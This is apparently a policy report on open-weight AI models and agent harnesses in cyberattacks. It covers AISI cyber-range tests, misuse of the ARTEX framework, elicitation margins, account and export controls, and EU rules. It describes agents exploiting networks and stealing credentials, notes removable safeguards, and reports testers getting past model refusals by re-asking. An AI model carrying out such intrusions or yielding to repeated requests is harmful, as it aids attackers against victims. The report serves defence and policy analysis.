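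Closed models have improved again since July. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated network with much stronger security and no planted attack route. They succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models' safeguards were off and the network had no human defenders. A configuration mistake also let the agents reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones.

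AISI did not test any open-weight models on Zero Energy, so it is unclear how far behind they are on a network like this. AISI had warned in July that its figures did not predict whether open-weight models would match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### What attackers have done so far

In November 2025, Anthropic said it had disrupted a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, the first widely reported attack run largely by agents. According to Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent*, the agents followed a script, looking for ways into the targets, exploiting weaknesses, moving between machines inside the networks and analysing what they found. People had presumably prepared the script and chosen the purpose. Anthropic could intervene, presumably because the agents depended on its models.

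A year later, the most prominent attack harness was ARTEX, a free, open-source program that a developer put on GitHub in the summer of 2026 for authorised security testing. A user states a goal in ordinary language, and several agents then search a network for weaknesses, exploit them and copy data with little further help. In its *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), the FBI warned on 13 November that criminals and other attackers had been using it since at least August. In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to controlling an account with special rights in less than three hours.

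ARTEX has no model of its own and works with both closed and open-weight models. The clearest case of an open harness combined with a closed model is an attack on three South Korean banks. A Chinese-speaking attacker used ARTEX with Claude Code agents and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*.

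More often, attackers seem to use ARTEX with an open-weight model. In the copies of ARTEX that investigators examined under attackers' control, DeepSeek's Flash models were by far the most common. The FBI attributes this to the models' ability, low price and lack of visible resistance to requests presented as security testing. The price and ARTEX's reliance on outside providers suggest that many of these attackers paid a hosting service instead of running the weights themselves. If so, a provider could still have noticed them and closed their accounts.

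None of the documented cases clearly involves an open-weight model in a harness the attackers wrote themselves. In the closest case, ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports, citing Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that Russian hackers adapt and retrain open models for intelligence work instead of building their own. This use depends more directly on open weights, since an attacker generally can't retrain a closed model without its developer's cooperation.

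Other ARTEX cases show the scale of the attacks, but the public accounts don't identify the model the attackers used. South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations and the theft of about 8.2 million records, most of it with ARTEX. iAfrica also reports that the security company CrowdStrike linked a Chinese spying group, Vapor Panda, to attacks on more than 200 organisations, at least nine of which were compromised. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* says the group breached about 140 targets in 11 days, but it may have counted individual computers or attempts.

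Reports differ on the damage from an attack on customers of the backup service ConnectWise. The FBI says the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' systems, whereas NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* describes attempted sign-ins. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised systems, which is a safer minimum.

Recent attacks on governments are harder to use as evidence. According to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026), Canada found a breach in its export permit system on 25 November, and the European Commission had detected an AI-assisted attack a month earlier. ARTEX was reportedly behind the Commission attack. The British prime minister also called an attack on the country's welfare department AI-enabled, but he didn't explain what the AI had done or whether people were directing it (Martin, *Cyberattack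 on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, 2026).

### Reasons to expect a modest effect

The NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but it doesn't think they depend on new techniques. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports the agency as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that the agents' tools give a typical attacker no new capability. Attackers usually exploit default or leaked passwords, badly configured servers and poorly protected connections between programs. The agency believes ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen.

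An agent also doesn't supply everything an attack needs. In The Last Ones, the agent starts with access to the network, and the designers know there is a route that works. A real attacker has to find a way in, maintain servers to operate from, and learn which systems hold anything valuable. If the lower count is right, Vapor Panda's low success rate suggests that these obstacles still stop most attempts.

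Current attack harnesses are also easy to notice because they send so many requests. Defenders can limit requests from each account and plant fake credentials that no legitimate user would touch. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* explains that fake credentials give early warning and use up an agent's time and budget. The NCSC warns that future harnesses might be quieter.

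Defenders can use open-weight models and public harnesses too. ARTEX and similar programs began as tools for finding weaknesses before criminals do. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. Like an attacker, someone who examines attack code may find an open-weight model more useful than a closed one because it refuses less.

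Attackers would still have agents if nobody had released any weights. The attack on the South Korean banks involved Claude Code, and the NCSC says attackers also buy access through illegal resellers. According to The Vanguard USA, Amazon recorded a campaign in October and November in which ARTEX agents stole keys to AI services and used them to run the search for more keys. An open-weight model adds less to an attacker's abilities when the attacker can easily get stolen access to a stronger closed model.

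### Reasons to expect a larger one

Attacks can do much more harm without becoming more sophisticated. The expected number of break-ins is the number of targets multiplied by the chance of success at each. A skilled group that attacks 10 organisations and succeeds at 20% of them breaks into two, while an agent that attacks 1,000 and succeeds at 1% breaks into ten. A forgotten password that nobody would have had time to look for becomes much more dangerous when searching takes almost no effort.

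The NCSC seems to be seeing this. It says the new harnesses work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run at scale. The FBI says people with minimal technical skill can use ARTEX for complex attacks on several targets at once. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* adds that the noise ARTEX makes may not help defenders much, because an attack can succeed before they organise a response.

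The NCSC's statement about capability is therefore compatible with a large effect on the least skilled attackers. An agent that exploits familiar weaknesses makes an expert faster, but it may let a beginner carry out an attack that they otherwise couldn't. None of the published investigations measures how large these gains are, because that would require comparing people of similar skill on the same task, some using ordinary tools, some a closed agent and some an open-weight agent.

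David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now, because organisations can't yet rely on autonomous defence. A company also has to test its repairs and keep its services running, while an attacker can tolerate many failures.

Open weights also weaken the defence that worked against GTG-1002. A closed provider can watch for abuse, ban users and withdraw a model. AISI says developers permanently lose these options once weights are public, because users can remove the safeguards and run copies on private machines. Even attackers who rent an open-weight model are harder to stop, because if one hosting company bans them, they can switch to another that offers the same model.

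The harness is just as hard to withdraw. ARTEX's developer removed it from GitHub on 8 October, but copies, modified versions and a commercial edition remained. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that the developer denied responsibility for the crimes. In early November, researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. Separately, the company Infrawatch counted 10,848 services running ARTEX or similar programs on 8,105 machines. Some of these probably belong to legitimate testers, and neither count would include installations behind a firewall.

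ARTEX had at most 2,000 GitHub stars after ten weeks, far fewer than OpenManus, so a harness evidently doesn't need to be popular to do damage.

So far, the spread of harnesses appears to have done more to increase the number and speed of ordinary attacks than to give small groups the most advanced skills. It is harder to tell how much open weights have contributed. Attackers' preference for DeepSeek is good evidence that they find cheap, permissive models useful, but many could probably have continued with another model at a higher price or with a greater risk of a ban. Open weights would matter more if closed providers got better at keeping attackers out, or if an open-weight model could finish the exploits that Kimi K3 could not.

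### Beyond computer security

There is much less evidence about other kinds of misuse. AISI says its security tests don't support conclusions about other abilities. Amazon's account of ARTEX activity describes one campaign in which attackers used live deepfakes, computer-generated video that imitates a person, to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. The campaign involved fraud as well as hacking, but the account doesn't show how much the agents contributed.

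CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models it tested. But CAISI graded only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answer was correct, and a detailed wrong answer could waste an attacker's time. The test also consisted of questions and answers, so it doesn't show whether a harness would make the model more dangerous. An agent can try a computer attack, see at once whether it worked and try again, but it can't check a biological procedure as quickly because someone would have to carry it out in a laboratory.

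## What can developers and governments still control?

Copies of ARTEX stayed online after its developer took it down, and downloaded weights are just as hard to recall. Developers and governments have more influence before release, when they decide what to test and publish. Afterwards, they can still act on what an agent needs to run, such as accounts, hosting and chips. How much these controls matter depends partly on who benefits when a harness becomes public.

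### Who gains from a public harness?

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, asked a similar question about training. The cost of training a model to a given standard falls as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In their model, performance is

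*p* = *f*(*i*)

where *i* is the money spent on computing power for training and *f* improves over time. This has two effects. More people can afford any given level of performance (the access effect), and the same budget buys everyone better performance (the performance effect). Capabilities therefore spread, but the biggest spenders stay ahead and usually reach new ones first.

To apply this to harnesses, let *i* be the model's ability and *f* the harness. A better public harness lets a weaker model reach a given standard and also improves stronger models. This broadly fits the measurements, in which every model improved when researchers transferred an optimised harness to it and, on ProgramBench, OpenCode helped the newest models most.

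The argument applies less well when the leader already has the harness. The leak of Claude Code benefited others but not Anthropic. Harness designs also spread faster than training methods. Pilz and colleagues write that leading developers' algorithms now reach others only through leaks, parallel discovery and staff who change jobs, whereas harness developers copy each other's features within three months.

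Leading developers also lose their advantage on tasks where better performance stops being useful, a limit Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling. Trying leaked passwords on badly configured servers is probably close to that ceiling, so a better model adds little. Better models still help with writing new exploits, and closed models remain well ahead at that task.

### Keeping the code private

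Secrecy can protect features that nobody outside the company has seen, such as Claude Code's unreleased ones, but little else when public harnesses are nearly as good. The small NanoHarness, for example, achieved about four-fifths of Claude Code's improvement on ProgramBench.

Keeping a harness secret can also make safety tests less reliable. If the outsiders who ran the gpt-oss models without OpenAI's harness had been testing for a dangerous skill, they might have judged the models safe. Publishing a matching harness with the weights would give independent testers a more accurate result, though it would also help attackers.

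### Restricting accounts

Anthropic sells Claude through flat-rate subscriptions and through an API that charges by the token. By late 2025, OpenCode and several other harnesses let people use their subscriptions by sending requests that looked like Claude Code's. On 9 January 2026, according to aicentral's *Escape Velocity*, Anthropic's servers began rejecting subscription logins from any program except Claude Code.

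VentureBeat reports two explanations. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, said that outside harnesses caused faults Anthropic couldn't diagnose. Users suspected that the reason was cost. One user estimated that a month of Claude Code could easily use more than $1,000 worth of tokens at API prices, while the top subscription cost $200.

Anthropic's next proposal suggests that cost was at least part of the reason. In May, it announced that outside tools could use subscriptions again, but only through a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200, charged at full API rates. Zed (2026), whose code editor was affected, estimated that subscriptions had made agent use 15 to 30 times cheaper than the API. Meanwhile, OpenAI was offering new business customers two free months of Codex, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). Anthropic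 paused its plan on 15 June, the day it was due to start. Its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) confirms that use through outside tools still counts towards ordinary subscription limits.

Anthropic still restricts logins. Under its rules as of 9 November, developers may not offer a Claude login in their own applications or send requests through their users' subscriptions. They can use API keys, and people can sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code that runs inside another product.

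OpenCode gained 18,000 GitHub stars in the two weeks after the block. aicentral reports that its monthly users grew from 650,000 in its first five months to 7.5 million by mid-2026. OpenAI also began allowing people to use their ChatGPT subscriptions in OpenCode, OpenHands, RooCode and Pi. Y Combinator, an OpenCode investor, says in a post reproduced by traeai that the block unintentionally fuelled OpenCode's growth. besthub.dev says the dispute sped up the growth but was not its only cause, and suggests that some developers starred the project in protest.

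The block therefore limited cheap access to Claude, but it probably also sent people to a harness that can run open-weight models. The user figures don't show how many of them switched models. Account controls work better against particular customers. Anthropic can ban an attacker, and it has cut off competitors, including OpenAI in August 2025. These controls don't affect someone who runs downloaded weights, and people with stolen or resold accounts can get around them for a time.

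### Testing before the weights are public

If a new harness makes a closed model dangerous, its developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model, but the developer of an open-weight model has to anticipate that harness before release. Users may also later fine-tune the open-weight model, give it more computing time or provide tools that the testers didn't try.

Weak elicitation can hide a lot of a model's ability. The AI Security Institute says research has found gains from better elicitation comparable to training a model with five to 20 times as much computing power. Pilz and colleagues write that the computing power used to train the largest models doubled about every six months. At that rate, a five- to 20-fold increase would take roughly 14 to 26 months.

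A developer can reduce this problem by testing the model in several strong public harnesses, including one with the tools it used in training, and taking the best result. The developer can then add a margin for future improvements. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers' safety policies, includes such margins for evaluations.

Suppose a developer decides not to publish a model's weights if the model could solve 60% of a set of dangerous tasks. A test with a weaker harness could wrongly put the model below that limit. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests ordinary terminal work, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 51.7% of tasks in a harness with only a shell and 61.8% in one that Lin and colleagues had optimised for GPT-5.4. Those scores would fall on either side of the limit, even though the weights were the same.

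The margin works better in odds than in percentage points, because a model that already scores 95% can't gain another ten points. If *p* is the share of tasks solved, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). The better harness raised DeepSeek's odds from 1.07 to 1.62, or by a factor of 1.5. The factors for the other two models in that experiment were 1.3 and 1.2. A cautious evaluator could use the largest factor and approve release only if

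1.5 × *p*/(1 − *p*) < 0.6/0.4

The model would then have to score below 50% before release, and DeepSeek's score of 51.7% would fail. With only 89 tasks, a model could also score below 50% by chance, so the evaluator would need a measured score of about 41% or less to be 95% confident that the true score was below 50%.

Three models and one harness are too few to set a real margin, and gains on terminal tasks may not predict gains on dangerous ones. A margin also can't correct a serious harness mismatch. gpt-oss-120b scored 26% in the public ranking and 62.4% in OpenAI's own tests, a 4.7-fold difference in the odds of success. A margin that large would block many harmless releases, so testers need to look for mismatches in the logs instead.

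### Releasing in stages

A developer can offer a model through its own service before publishing the weights, and can still decide to withhold them until then. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 this way, and the British and American institutes tested the model in the eleven days between the two releases. Eleven days is enough time to run a planned set of tests, but not for outsiders to discover what the model can do in harnesses they haven't built yet.

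Developers can also publish a weaker model and keep the strongest one closed. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Meta released Muse Spark Open for agents and programming while keeping the more advanced Muse Wonder private. Meta's Alexandr Wang said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons.

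The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes that laboratories publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. In return, they would receive protection from antitrust law so that they could cooperate on security. A schedule would give defenders time to prepare, but it wouldn't bind developers in other countries, and publication would still be irreversible.

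### Hosting, exports and chips

Many people who use open-weight models, apparently including many ARTEX attackers, rent them from hosting companies. Governments could require these companies to identify large customers, watch for attacks and close abusive accounts. This would work best for models such as Kimi K3, which few people can run themselves, and would do little about models that fit on a laptop.

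Governments can restrict access to a closed model much more abruptly. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Lawfare reports that the government cited a possible way around the models' security safeguards, and that it had previously applied export controls to chips but never to an AI model.

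Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day under a licence that lets anyone download and run it. The company must have prepared the release before the order, but the timing shows the limits of the government's control. The US government could make a closed model unavailable overnight, but an open-weight model about as capable as closed models from a few months earlier was now permanently available.

Chip controls make it harder to train large models and to host them for many users. Just Security argues that export controls still impose costs and may buy time, but can't determine who leads in AI once innovation spreads through open weights. Chip controls also have little effect on harnesses, which run on ordinary computers, or on small models that people have already downloaded.

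### Using the time before capabilities spread

Policy researchers call the months between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. Defenders can use this time to repair software and prepare for attacks. Pilz and colleagues describe this period as critical for limiting harm. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in computer security, which gives an idea of how long the buffer lasts.

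If nobody notices a closed model's dangerous skill at first, defenders have less time than the full lag between that model's release and open-weight models reaching the same skill. Suppose the lag is four months. If testers discover the skill one month after release, and defenders need another month to get access to the closed model, two months remain for repairs. If testers discover it two months before release, with the same delay for access, defenders have five months.

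The developers with early access therefore have to look for dangerous skills before release, tell governments and defenders what they find, and let defenders use the strongest models. They also have to protect the weights, because a theft would end the buffer at once. The June order worked against part of this, because withdrawing the two models from everyone took them from defenders too.

Governments can help by arranging for companies to share test results, as Pilz and colleagues recommend. But organisations still have to install the repairs, and a small one may not manage that in two months. Preparation may also fail where attack is much easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues give an example from biology, where even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. They want governments to develop ways to restrict the spread of such capabilities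 in advance.

### What the law requires

European law has the most detailed rules for open-weight models. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the AI Act's text as of 27 July 2026, requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, provide information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and summarise the training data. Developers who release a model under a genuinely open licence and publish its weights, architecture and usage information are exempt from the first two duties. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, whose advanced capabilities could cause widespread harm.

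Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, try to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks (Springlex, *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, 2024). According to CSET, they must also report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed only about five to 15 developers would have the duties that apply to such models. The threshold is based on training, so improvements from a harness added later don't count towards it. By a common approximation, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with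 27 billion parameters would reach the threshold only after about 62 trillion tokens. A capable model that runs on a laptop could therefore stay below the threshold no matter how good its harness became.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories carry out a full risk assessment before they put a model with systemic risk on the market. The code covers models rather than complete systems, so the makers of OpenCode have no duties under it. But a model's developer should still consider, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, what software others may combine with the model and what computing power is available to run it. A public harness that millions of people use is clearly foreseeable.

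According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code's third appendix also requires testers to match the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse the model, and gives scaffolding, tools and fine-tuning as examples of what to vary. A developer who only asked the model questions in a chat window would probably not meet this requirement.

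After release, signatories review their safety framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if a model's capabilities have changed materially. A much better harness could count as such a change. After a review, the developer of a closed model can set new limits on it. A developer that has published its weights can warn people, change its hosted version or hold back the next model, but copies of the weights remain in use.

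Meta refused to sign the code, and developers that don't sign must show compliance in another way. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, according to TechCentral.ie. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that developers outside the EU must appoint a representative there before they put a model on the European market. This requirement matters because most leading open-weight models are Chinese, though enforcement would be difficult against a developer with no business in Europe.

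US export rules have treated published weights more leniently than private ones. A January 2025 rule would have controlled the weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but exempted any weights already public. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The June 2026 order was issued under a different power, as a letter informing one company that it needed a licence. According to Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreign user, and an article in Lawfare also casts doubt on whether remote use counts.

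China's main rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures exclude organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the Chinese public, so they appear to regulate hosted chatbots more directly than model weights published for users abroad.

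### Openness and restriction

Supporters of open weights often argue first that they give organisations control over their data. A hospital or law firm can run an open model without sending records to its developer. Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) lists this among the reasons organisations adopt open models, along with lower costs and less dependence on a few suppliers. Canada's national AI strategy makes a similar case. The June order strengthened that case because Anthropic's customers lost access overnight, and nobody can switch off a model that users have downloaded.

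Open weights also help competition. Manhattan Institute points out that any company with servers can host a published model, which pushes prices towards the cost of computing. AISI says some of its safety research needs access to weights, and defenders can study attacks with models that refuse less often. A letter hosted by Microsoft, with more than 270 signatories by August, urges US policymakers to avoid premature limits on open weights, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Microsoft sells hosting for open models, so it also has a commercial interest.

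The main argument for restriction is that a developer can't correct a mistake once the weights are public. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that open models "potentially present a higher risk". His company sells closed models, but he wants tests for all powerful models, open or closed. That position is consistent with the attacks so far, some of which used closed models.

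The two sides disagree most about what happens if American developers hold back. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the US must make safer open-weight models a national priority or leave the field to China. The Manhattan Institute adds that independent tests found Chinese models much easier to manipulate than American ones. Ordinary businesses would benefit from a safer alternative because they have no reason to remove its safeguards. Attackers do, though with some models they may not need to. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers simply asked again a few times.
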